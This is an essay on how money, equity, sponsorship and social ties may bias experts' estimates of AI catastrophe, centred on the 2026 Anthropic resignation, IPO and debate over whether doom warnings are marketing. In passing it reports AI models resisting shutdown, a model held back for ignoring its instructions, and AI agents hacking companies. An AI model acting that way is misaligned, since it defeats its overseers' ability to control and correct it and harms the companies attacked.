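Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy on 98 business students by asking half of the pairs to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676. One of the 23 pairs who listed their weaknesses failed to settle (4%), compared with nine of the 26 other pairs (35%).

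Just telling people about the bias did not reduce it. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues found that participants who learned about the bias expected their opponents to have it but seemed to think they were immune. The two sides in the AI debate talk about each other in a similar way.

The remedy has a mixed record. In the study of 468 law students, listing weaknesses reduced the bias in predictions of the award but not in judgements of fairness. Other researchers tried the technique on practising lawyers with real cases and found that it did not work. They suspected that people more deeply invested in the outcome were harder to correct. This is a reason to doubt that a researcher with a large shareholding could correct her own bias by listing counterarguments, though doing so takes very little effort.

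Professionals can also pick comparisons that suit their interests. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein describe their study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When each side said which other school districts it considered comparable, its choices reflected a self-serving bias. Forecasters of AI risk make a similar choice when they pick a reference class. Comparing AI with past technologies gives a reassuring answer, while comparing it with the arrival of a more capable species does not. Both comparisons are defensible, so a forecaster's interests can easily affect the choice.

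### What the drug industry's money buys

Medicine has the best data on what happens to research when a company with a stake in the answer pays for it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At those ratios, if half of the independent studies of a drug were favourable on each measure, about 64% of the sponsored studies would find that it worked and 67% would reach a favourable overall conclusion.

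Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked and low on overall conclusions. They found only four papers on harmful side effects, and the confidence interval, 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to support any conclusion. Sponsored studies drew conclusions that agreed with their own results 0.83 times as often as other studies did.

The usual quality checks would not have revealed the problem. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments, following them up or reporting all the planned outcomes, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can affect the outcome, including how it frames the question, designs the study and words the conclusions. For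 example, a company can get a favourable result by testing its new drug against a weak rival, even if the scientists are scrupulous.

These ratios describe studies, so they cannot show what any scientist wanted or believed. A favourable conclusion might come from a scientist who lied, one who fooled herself, or one the company hired because she already liked the drug. Part of the difference could be innocent, if companies mostly pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results, but their review could not separate these explanations.

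Money may have more room to influence what experts say and believe about AI risk than about drugs. A drug trial shows whether patients recovered, and an independent team can repeat it, but nobody can run a trial of human extinction. Tests of specific models are closer to drug trials, but a lab that tests its own model chooses the questions, the methods and the wording of the report.

### The trouble with declaring an interest

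The usual response to a financial conflict of interest is to make the expert declare it. Experiments by the psychologist Daylian Cain and colleagues suggest that this can backfire. Hagendorff and Meding (2020) summarise two findings from this work in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*. People who hear about a conflict do not discount the expert's advice enough, and sometimes trust the expert more for admitting it. Experts who have declared a conflict may also feel free to exaggerate, because declaring it has eased their conscience.

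Together these effects can leave a listener worse off. A lab employee might privately put some risk at 20% but tell the public 15%. If she has to disclose her shares first, she may feel entitled to argue her side and say 8%. A listener who allows for her interest might raise that to 11%, which is further from her real opinion than the 15% he would have believed without the disclosure.

Conflict-of-interest declarations still help people who can do more than adjust their own estimates. An editor can send the paper to an independent reviewer, and a regulator can ask someone else to repeat the test. Hagendorff and Meding want machine-learning conferences to require such declarations despite the side effects.

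### Who pays AI experts, and for which mistakes

An employee has a financial reason to stay on good terms with her employer, so the effect of her salary on her estimate of AI risk depends on what the employer thinks. If the company dismisses talk of catastrophe, the safe opinion for her career is that the risk is tiny. At a company that calls AI dangerous and builds it anyway, the safe opinion is that the danger is real and the company is handling it well. That company would not welcome the view that the risk is negligible, or that it is high enough that the company should stop.

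Equity gives staff a direct interest in the company's growth. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that nearly all staff at AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to release. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. In January 2025 or earlier, one commenter estimated, without giving a source, that the large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity.

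Vesting gives employees another reason to stay. Suppose a researcher is due to receive $600,000 in shares each year for four years. If she resigns in protest after the first year, she gives up $1.8 million. If she stays and her warning halves the share price, she loses $1.2 million, of which $300,000 is from the first year's shares and $900,000 is from the other three years' shares.

Equity therefore rewards people for underestimating the danger of their own company's products. Its effect on a person's overall p(doom) is less obvious. A lab's shares will be worth most if AI becomes enormously powerful, and most catastrophe scenarios also assume that it will. A shareholder may be most comfortable believing that AI will transform the world and that a careless rival could cause a disaster, but that her own company can be trusted. Shares also make each employee's wealth depend on what her colleagues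 do, and Bénabou's model predicts shared denial in that situation.

Pledging shares to charity does not remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic matches its employees' donations of equity. According to one employee in 2025, relatively early staff could donate up to half of their shares with a three-to-one match, while later staff could donate up to a quarter with a one-to-one match. He had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of his own shares.

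An early employee with $1 million in shares who pledges half to charity keeps $500,000, and with the company's match, charities stand to receive $2 million. If the share price then falls by half, and the company pays its match in shares too, she loses $250,000 instead of the $500,000 she would have lost without the pledge, but the charities lose $1 million. Her personal stake has halved, but the total she cares about that depends on the share price has risen from $1 million to $2.5 million. The pledge therefore rewards the same error as ordinary equity, and she can feel generous while making it.

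The employee who described the terms did not think his shares affected him much. His colleagues wanted to give to similar causes and held far more equity than he did, so even without shares he would have had about 99% of his charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. He said he had probably never thought about his equity when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Another participant replied that not noticing an influence is poor evidence that there is none, and the bargaining experiments support that reply.

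**Grants to safety organisations** reward the belief that AI risk is large and that more research would reduce it. An organisation founded to reduce a danger has trouble raising money if the danger turns out to be small, and a funder has little reason to pay for research by someone who thinks catastrophe is 99.9% certain whatever anyone does. Funders may also simply choose applicants who already agree with them.

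If employees of AI companies give their shares to safety organisations, those organisations will also gain a financial interest in the companies' success. A charity that expects a large gift of Anthropic stock would have a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI in general but to criticise Anthropic less. The accusation that safety charities are alarmist for money would then be at most half right, because it leaves out the second incentive.

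**Company money** influences university research partly through the choice of subject. Hagendorff and Meding searched almost 11,000 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. They found that 15% to 20% of the papers written entirely by university researchers named a technology company in their acknowledgements. The share of papers written jointly by university and company researchers rose by 3.6 percentage points a year. Only three of all the papers searched contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

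These figures predate the chatbot boom, so the share may be very different now. They also measure funding only roughly. An acknowledgement that mentions Google might be for a grant or just for an engineer's comments on a draft, and the search missed academics who did not mention that they also worked for a company. A professor who hopes for another grant, or for jobs for her students, has a reason to avoid embarrassing the sponsor and to study problems it finds useful. She has more reason to neglect the risks of the sponsor's products than to hold any particular p(doom). But Hagendorff and Meding found that company papers discussed social impact about as much as academic papers did, so company researchers were not simply avoiding the subject.

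### Should the people who assess risk own shares?

The LessWrong post proposes paying risk assessors in cash, so that they lose nothing if they recommend stopping a model. The change is modest, since the company could keep their total pay the same.

Some commenters objected to the cost of replacing employees' shares with cash, which by one calculation would be an extra $600 million a year for a thousand employees. Others replied that only a small fraction of the staff assess risk. For 50 such people, the same assumptions would give $30 million a year. A company that can sell shares to investors can raise that much without giving any to its evaluators.

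Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Safety staff and the people who attack models to find their weaknesses clearly do, but senior executives usually have the final say and own far more equity. A rule that covers only safety staff leaves the largest conflicts of interest in place. It could also discourage people on other teams from moving into safety work, particularly if the cash they received instead of shares turned out to be worth less. One commenter would have preferred that no technical or policy employee held ordinary equity, and suggested shares that pay out only if AI safely brings the world enormous benefits. Those shares would reward the right outcome, but someone would still have to judge whether it had happened, and everyone holding the shares would want them to decide that it had.

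A researcher who joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on the character and guiding principles of its model Claude explained publicly why he would take the equity. He agreed that it created a real conflict of interest, since it could bias his judgement and the best decision for a shareholder might not be the best one for the world. But he thought the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to give some of it away, and he also valued the security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and being able to help his family and perhaps raise children. He noted that a cash salary can bias people too, because they may avoid making trouble for fear of losing it.

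He planned to accept the shares for now, make sure he could always afford to leave, and give the shares up later if his role or his view of the drawbacks changed. He was more candid about his pay than most people are. The plan's weakness is that he would have to decide when the conflict had become serious enough to act on while owning shares that might affect his decision. A rule set in advance, such as one requiring him to sell once he has a say in whether a model is released, would depend less on his judgement at the time.

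Several participants in these discussions thought money was the smaller problem. The employee who had pledged half of his shares believed that friends, colleagues and a respected job distorted his thinking far more than money did, and that living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably had at least ten times the effect. He may be right about himself, but he could not measure either effect. A company can also change how it pays people much more easily than it can change their friends.

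The most interesting objection to paying evaluators in cash is that a warning is more convincing when it costs the speaker money. Suppose cash-paid evaluators raise the alarm about 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Their alarm then raises a listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 5% to about 17%, as in the earlier example of an expert's warning. If evaluators who hold shares raise it about 50% of dangerous models and only 5% of safe ones, their alarm should raise the same listener's estimate to 34%. But the shareholders also miss half of the dangerous models, compared with a fifth for the cash-paid evaluators, so when they say nothing, the chance of danger is still 2.7%, about twice what it would be if cash-paid evaluators had said nothing.

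In the comments on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a reply to this objection was that a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that its response does not depend on how much the evaluator sacrificed by speaking. The person who had raised the objection agreed but doubted that companies would work that way, and still supported paying evaluators in cash.

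A warning that costs the speaker money also convinces only people who believe that it does. Colleagues at the same lab know how a delayed release would affect the value of their shares. Outsiders often assume that talk of extinction helps sell the technology by making it sound powerful, so to them a shareholder who warns of catastrophe appears to be advertising.

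## Do AI companies warn of catastrophe because it pays?

The suspicion that warnings of catastrophe are advertising reached a mass audience in September 2026. Anthropic was preparing to go public when one of its researchers resigned, saying that AI could kill everyone, and a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Many people concluded that the company must gain from such warnings, but they disagreed about what it gained. Evidence against one kind of gain often has no bearing on the others.

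### The resignation and the share offering

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing to build AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers who saw the hazards kept working because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety.

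Coxon expected people to call his warning a marketing stunt and denied it in advance. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Yeniçağ's Turkish version of his thread, includes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, then admit their fears in private. We would expect people who exaggerate for profit to sound more alarmed in public than in private. But Coxon is only one witness, and outsiders cannot check what executives tell their colleagues.

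In his reply, Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. He also admitted that his employer, Anthropic, was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make AI far cleverer than people do what people intend. His colleague Samuel Marks added that the more senior employees were generally more concerned. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports support from outside the company too. Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed not unreasonable.

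Others were unconvinced. The AI researcher Gary Marcus knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". Michael's own department was in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of the company's models. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wanted the share offering paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

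On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down, while Anthropic continued to prepare its share offering. By the end of the month reporters had seen its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, in which Anthropic warned that advanced AI posed "existential risks to humanity". Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

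### What a company could gain

The simplest commercial explanation is that warnings of catastrophe advertise how powerful AI is. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes this case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He writes that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails. He accepts that the risks may be real, and thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Serazio could therefore be right even if Hubinger is sincere. But an unintended sales benefit cannot explain why Hubinger believes in the danger. It would affect people's beliefs only if companies noticed it and started rewarding staff who gave warnings.

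Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks AI companies noticed long ago that warning of catastrophe is good marketing. In her April 2026 column in The Straits Times, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, she recalls that OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019, saying it was too dangerous, then released it with no result except more curiosity about the company. Anthropic had just said something similar about its Mythos model, which only a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, could use. Olson also cites research going back to the 1940s which found that people argue more persuasively when they admit weaknesses, especially to a sceptical audience.

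Her argument fits some warnings better than others. Anthropic said that Mythos could find unknown flaws in several operating systems, a skill many customers would pay for. Resisting shutdown is a fault that few customers want in a model. The investment researcher Trevor Noren told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" raised doubts about whether AI companies could grow as planned (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). Hubinger's post was about a fault of this kind, which he said nobody yet knew how to fix.

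Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, described a cleverer sales pitch in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch from the time of SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California. A company can tell customers that its competitors' AI is dangerous and its own is safe. Anthropic comes fairly close to this in its prospectus, where it states that building trustworthy AI is a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it" (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Hubinger's post would work poorly as this kind of pitch, because he said his own company was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

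Ng also thinks that some entrepreneurs use the supposed danger to attract investors, on the reasoning that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. The tech critic Paris Marx likewise argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that such stories generate press coverage and impress potential investors. Anthropic's prospectus is written for potential investors, and Wang and Soni counted about 80 pages of risks in its 261-page main body (31%). SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had used about 38 pages of 277 (14%) for risks in its own prospectus.

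The length of Anthropic's risk section is weak evidence, however. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks before they go public. They have a legal reason to do so, because shareholders who lose money may sue over a danger that the company didn't disclose. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who is himself very worried about AI, read the public version of the filing closely. He wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal company. If talk of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic would probably have emphasized it, although lawyers may have toned the document down.

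### Distraction and regulatory capture

Talk of extinction could also distract people from harms that AI companies are causing now. Marx thinks the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies. The case for this explanation is that reporters and legislators have limited time, so a hearing about superintelligence may replace one about power stations or copyright. A company would much rather discuss a disaster that may never happen than harms it might have to pay for next year.

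If companies warned of catastrophe in September 2026 to distract from other harms, it went badly. Big Technology observed that American politicians used the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses, and said the warnings might well lead to pauses in data centre construction. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival and 80% expected it to cause widespread job losses. Fear of extinction had evidently not displaced fear of job losses. These figures don't show what would have happened without the warnings, and some harms may still have received less attention than they deserved.

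The most popular commercial explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Ng says that companies training large models have pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* makes the broader claim that committed activists and companies such as Anthropic both want to install "permanent gatekeepers" who would shut out independent developers. The Dossier accepts that most people who warn about AI are sincere, so in its account the same policy happens to serve both ideological and financial goals.

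Large companies can benefit from expensive rules. If a safety law cost every developer $50 million a year, a start-up with annual sales of $100 million would spend half its revenue on compliance. For Anthropic, the same amount would be less than 0.2% of the $33.2 billion it took in during the first nine months of 2026. A company could support such a law out of real concern and also welcome the harm to its smaller competitors.

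The companies' actual lobbying fits the theory of regulatory capture less neatly. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on developers of the most advanced models, and the governor vetoed it. Believers in the theory can reply that firms only want rules they have written themselves. That may be true, but showing it requires checking, bill by bill, whether a company supports the ones that reduce danger or the ones that mainly burden its rivals.

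The proposals that followed Coxon's resignation would also have hit the largest companies hardest. One bill would pause advanced development until lawmakers had set safety rules. Coxon wants Anthropic to refuse to let AI build its own successors without human help, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Zvi calls this the company's core business plan and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it, so the company would have little financial reason to seek a ban.

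Large AI companies might benefit from an agreement to slow everyone down. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports a suspicion that calls to pace AI come from a wish to cut the enormous sums companies are spending on a race none of them can win. Suppose two labs each spend $100 billion a year and would have the same customers if each spent $40 billion. Neither can cut back alone without losing ground, but a pact would save them $60 billion each. They could easily present the pact to the public as a safety measure, though it would really be a cartel.

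The best commercial explanation of Amodei's essay is probably that AI companies want to limit their spending together, as a cartel would, because this accounts for his wish to slow the whole industry and not just Anthropic. Sincere fear accounts for it equally well, since a company afraid of careless rivals would also refuse to stop alone. The two motives would lead companies to seek different terms in an agreement. A cartel would be content with lower spending, while frightened people would want inspectors and would keep paying for safety research.

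### Are people outside the companies just as worried?

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has long taken AI risk seriously, wrote that it is "clearly false" that the companies' warnings are hype, a distraction or an attempt at regulatory capture (*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026). He argues that experts without ties to big AI companies are equally concerned, that the companies' leaders held the same views before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

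For the first reason, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also points to Yoshua Bengio, who turned to activism in 2023 without belonging to a major AI company, and Hinton, who left Google that year to speak about the danger. His third example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander adds that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

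This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear to sell products, because academics who will never own shares in Anthropic have no reason to help market its products. It is weaker evidence about how companies use the fear. A lab's staff could hold exactly the same range of views as university researchers, while its press office promoted the frightening views before a funding round and the reassuring ones before a hearing. Nobody at the lab would have a distorted belief, but what the public heard would still depend on money.

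There is some evidence that the labs do not promote frightening opinions. Zvi reports that when Palisade Research interviewed people from the labs about existential risk, most were former employees, because current ones are discouraged from discussing it. He says the pressure is mainly cultural, but some staff also lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. A company that profited from such talk would presumably want more of it, although it might want all of it to come from its chief executive. This evidence therefore rules out a general policy of encouraging alarm, but not a carefully managed one.

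Alexander's independent witnesses are not all equally independent. Kokotajlo and Coxon learned much of what they know inside the labs, and former staff may keep their shares. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. But he still owned shares in OpenAI. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, when the Stanford professor Robert Reich asked him in November why he hadn't given them up, he answered, "I like money, bro", and agreed that it was blood money. People on social media ridiculed him. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that a few days later he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

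Those shares make his warning less credible if talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies, but whether it does is in dispute. If such talk instead frightens investors and brings regulation, his warning put his own savings at risk. Publicity may have tempted him more, since he began a media tour on the day he resigned, according to Fortune (2026).

Outsiders may also become less independent. In *The Flood*, Leicht predicted in July 2026 that many lab employees who cared deeply about AI safety would soon be very rich, and that they would try to give much of their money to the few advocacy groups working on the subject in Washington. This would mostly not affect Alexander's academics, but the people who run those groups would be harder to count as unaffiliated if Anthropic's shareholders paid their salaries.

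### What Amodei said in 2013

Alexander's second reason is the strongest argument against the idea that companies made the danger up. On 27 October 2013 Amodei took part in a long discussion of how to prevent superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. The other participants included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about it. Amodei did not work in technology then, and OpenAI did not exist. He started Anthropic eight years later, so he is very unlikely to have been advertising it in 2013.

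Amodei has also long wanted the AI industry to coordinate. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried that companies would race one another and neglect safety, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei was therefore arguing for something like the position in his 2026 essay at a time when doing so annoyed his bosses and could do little for a share price. This makes the cartel explanation less convincing in his case, although it could still apply to the executives who agreed with him in 2026.

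People who believed in the risk early may still exaggerate it later. Someone who gave a 10% chance of disaster in 2013 might say 25% after a decade of praise, without realizing that the praise had raised their estimate. Ng describes people who begin with mild statements, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist, partly because they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. He offers this as his own observation and admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. Testing this explanation would require comparing a speaker's estimates over many years with the rewards and evidence available at the time.

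Sam Altman's statements show how difficult that is. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023 he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and he left extinction out of an optimistic essay in 2024. In 2026 he joined the calls for a slowdown. These dates fit both a cynical explanation and a more charitable one. The cynical one is that he warned of doom to raise money, stopped when regulation became a threat, and started again when a pact looked useful. The charitable one is that he became less worried as ChatGPT turned out to behave well and more worried when AI agents began hacking companies.

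Investors could also have favored founders who were already worried, without changing anyone's mind. Founders who think AI could end the world also take its potential more seriously than most, which investors like, and they attract gifted staff who share their worries. If investors therefore back them more often, fear of extinction will be more common among the heads of AI companies than among all the people who wanted to start one.

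Anthropic's history is compatible with this selection effect. Researchers who left OpenAI over safety concerns founded the company in 2021, and it has attracted many employees who share those concerns. Amodei's 2013 discussion is not evidence against this explanation, because the explanation requires that he was sincere from the beginning.

### Would the plot be worth it?

Alexander's third reason is that a company would be foolish to frighten people in this way. Big Technology similarly argues that the warnings, if meant as marketing, are a massive failure, because pauses and slowdowns would cost the labs so much. The warnings also carry a less obvious legal risk. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A senior employee's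 public statement that the technology could kill everyone would help the plaintiffs.

But companies often do foolish things, and a plan that backfired may have looked sensible beforehand. A warning may also bring one lab customers while the resulting regulation burdens the whole industry, so that lab can profit even if AI companies as a group are worse off. Alexander's third reason is therefore a strong argument against the claim that the entire industry is conspiring, but a weaker one against the claim that an ambitious founder is warning of catastrophe for profit.

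If fear of extinction were good for business, the leaders of the biggest technology companies should have been the loudest in spreading it. At the end of 2024, Elon Musk was the only one who had said outright that AI threatened human existence. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called that fear overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. His company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips for training large models, and its value grew from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

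Zuckerberg apparently saw talk of extinction as a threat to his business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to meet him in 2014, hoping to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

These examples make it hard to believe that large technology companies in general profit from fear, but they are weaker evidence about young labs. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who wants AI, whether or not the buyer thinks it could end the world. A start-up with no product has to persuade investors and talented researchers that it is working on the most important technology in history, and warning of catastrophe might help. Once the company is worth a trillion dollars, the same warning mostly attracts regulators. The commercial explanation is therefore more plausible for OpenAI in 2015 than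 for Anthropic in 2026, which is roughly the opposite of how people have used it.

### Warnings with a price

Warnings are easy to make, so both sides also point to the companies' actions. In late September OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, and Altman signalled that the company would not go ahead with its share offering while safety concerns were mounting. Each decision delayed income or the chance to raise money from the public. A company that warned of danger only to promote itself would have had less reason to make either decision.

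A sceptic can fairly answer both points. A model that ignores its instructions could embarrass customers and lead to lawsuits, so an entirely selfish company might have held it back too. Despite the delay, OpenAI also found money elsewhere. Reports in November put its value at $1.25 trillion in a private funding round. The shelved model shows that OpenAI takes misbehaving software seriously, but it does not show that its executives expect the end of the world.

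Anthropic has lost business over safeguards. Michael said in September that the Defense Department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company during their dispute over military use. The loss suggests that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for its principles, and it's hard to see how a firm trying to capture its regulators would benefit from fighting the Pentagon. But the dispute was about how soldiers use AI, not whether AI will escape human control.

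The company's record on slowing down is less impressive. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. It told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was part of staying at the frontier. According to Wang and Soni, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That seems very little for a company whose head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction above 10%. Zvi concludes from the public filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

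This doesn't prove that Amodei is pretending, because someone who sincerely feared a worse company taking the lead might do the same. But it does mean that Anthropic has so far given up little as a result of his essay. He went further on the day the shares began trading, when he promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary", without bending to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Outsiders can judge that promise the first time Anthropic has a profitable model ready, doubts its safety, and sees a competitor about to release something similar.

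Employees have also asked for a slowdown. In July 2026 roughly 1,400 staff of frontier AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to build the tools to pace automated AI development deliberately. Many of them presumably own shares that would fall if the government used those tools, so the letter is some evidence against the view that lab employees warn of danger to enrich themselves. But the signers lose nothing unless somebody acts on the letter, and they may have signed for many reasons, including that their friends did. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice. Robert O'Callahan gave up a job he enjoyed at Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

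### What investors made of it

Anthropic's offering seems at first to support Serazio. After ten weeks of headlines about extinction, the company sold its shares at $83, above its projected range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, up 17% from the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

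However, investors had a more ordinary reason to buy, which was Anthropic's growth. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of the same period in 2025, and a company growing that fast would attract buyers even if its researchers never mentioned extinction. At the offer price it was worth about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion that newspapers had expected in September, so someone could equally argue that the warnings lowered its value by half a trillion dollars. It is hard to tell whether the warnings raised or lowered the price, because there was no otherwise identical company whose employees said less about the risks.

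Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can at least measure how the price moves, compared with the share prices of similar companies, when someone at Anthropic issues a new warning. A consistent rise would show that warnings pay, and a consistent fall would show the opposite. The test wouldn't work for warnings that arrived with news of a more capable model, as Anthropic's warnings about Mythos did.

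## Are the people who warn of catastrophe caught up in groupthink and fear?

Dario Amodei and many others feared AI before they had any to sell, so money alone can't explain their belief in the danger. They may have reasoned well. The social explanation is that they adopted the belief from one another. On this account, a few persuasive writers convinced a small, close-knit community, which recruited and funded people who already agreed and grew more frightened the more it talked. Outsiders then mistook that community's opinion for the judgement of a whole profession.

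### A small world

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a hostile account of the circle warning of AI catastrophe, describes two overlapping movements, rationality and effective altruism. Rationality tries to teach people to reason better. It grew up around the LessWrong forum and the long essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Effective altruism tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, and many of its members decided that even a small chance of extinction justified large donations. The two groups mixed early, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area and at Oxford. Freethink attributes the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI to three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the since-convicted Sam Bankman-Fried.

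People in the community also read many of the same works. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It Is Still Intensifying* traces the idea of extinction by AI to LessWrong and to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He may have exaggerated his own website's influence. But if he was right, warnings from those companies are not independent findings, because the same ideas influenced their leaders.

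Freethink wants journalists to tell readers who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for their work, which is good advice. But it also calls the scenarios "riddled with holes" and adds that by now the validity of the claims hardly matters. Validity does matter, because holes in the scenarios would be the best reason to reject them, whoever paid for them.

A community like this meets some of Janis's conditions for groupthink, including a common ideology and some isolation from outsiders. But its members disagree about a lot. Their estimates of the risk run from about 10% to nearly 100%, and they have argued for years about whether AI will improve gradually or leap ahead inside one lab. They mostly agree that the risk is not tiny. A group can argue over 10% and 90% without anyone in it defending 0.1%. Selection alone could produce that, since someone who thinks the risk is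 0.1% has little reason to spend a career on it.

### Taylor's "scam" and Alexander's reply

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, gave a detailed social explanation in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". Timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A short timeline tends to raise p(doom) because it leaves less time to make AI safe, though it does not by itself imply a high p(doom).

Taylor thought several pressures led people to predict AGI too early. An organisation that expects AGI soon can raise more money than one that expects it in a century. Fear adds to the pressure, because anyone who thinks a rival is close will pay to get there first. Secrecy then protects the forecast, because outsiders can't refute it without seeing the reasons for it. Taylor described an organisation that claimed that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, that many of its reasons were secret,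 and that publishing them would help someone build it sooner.

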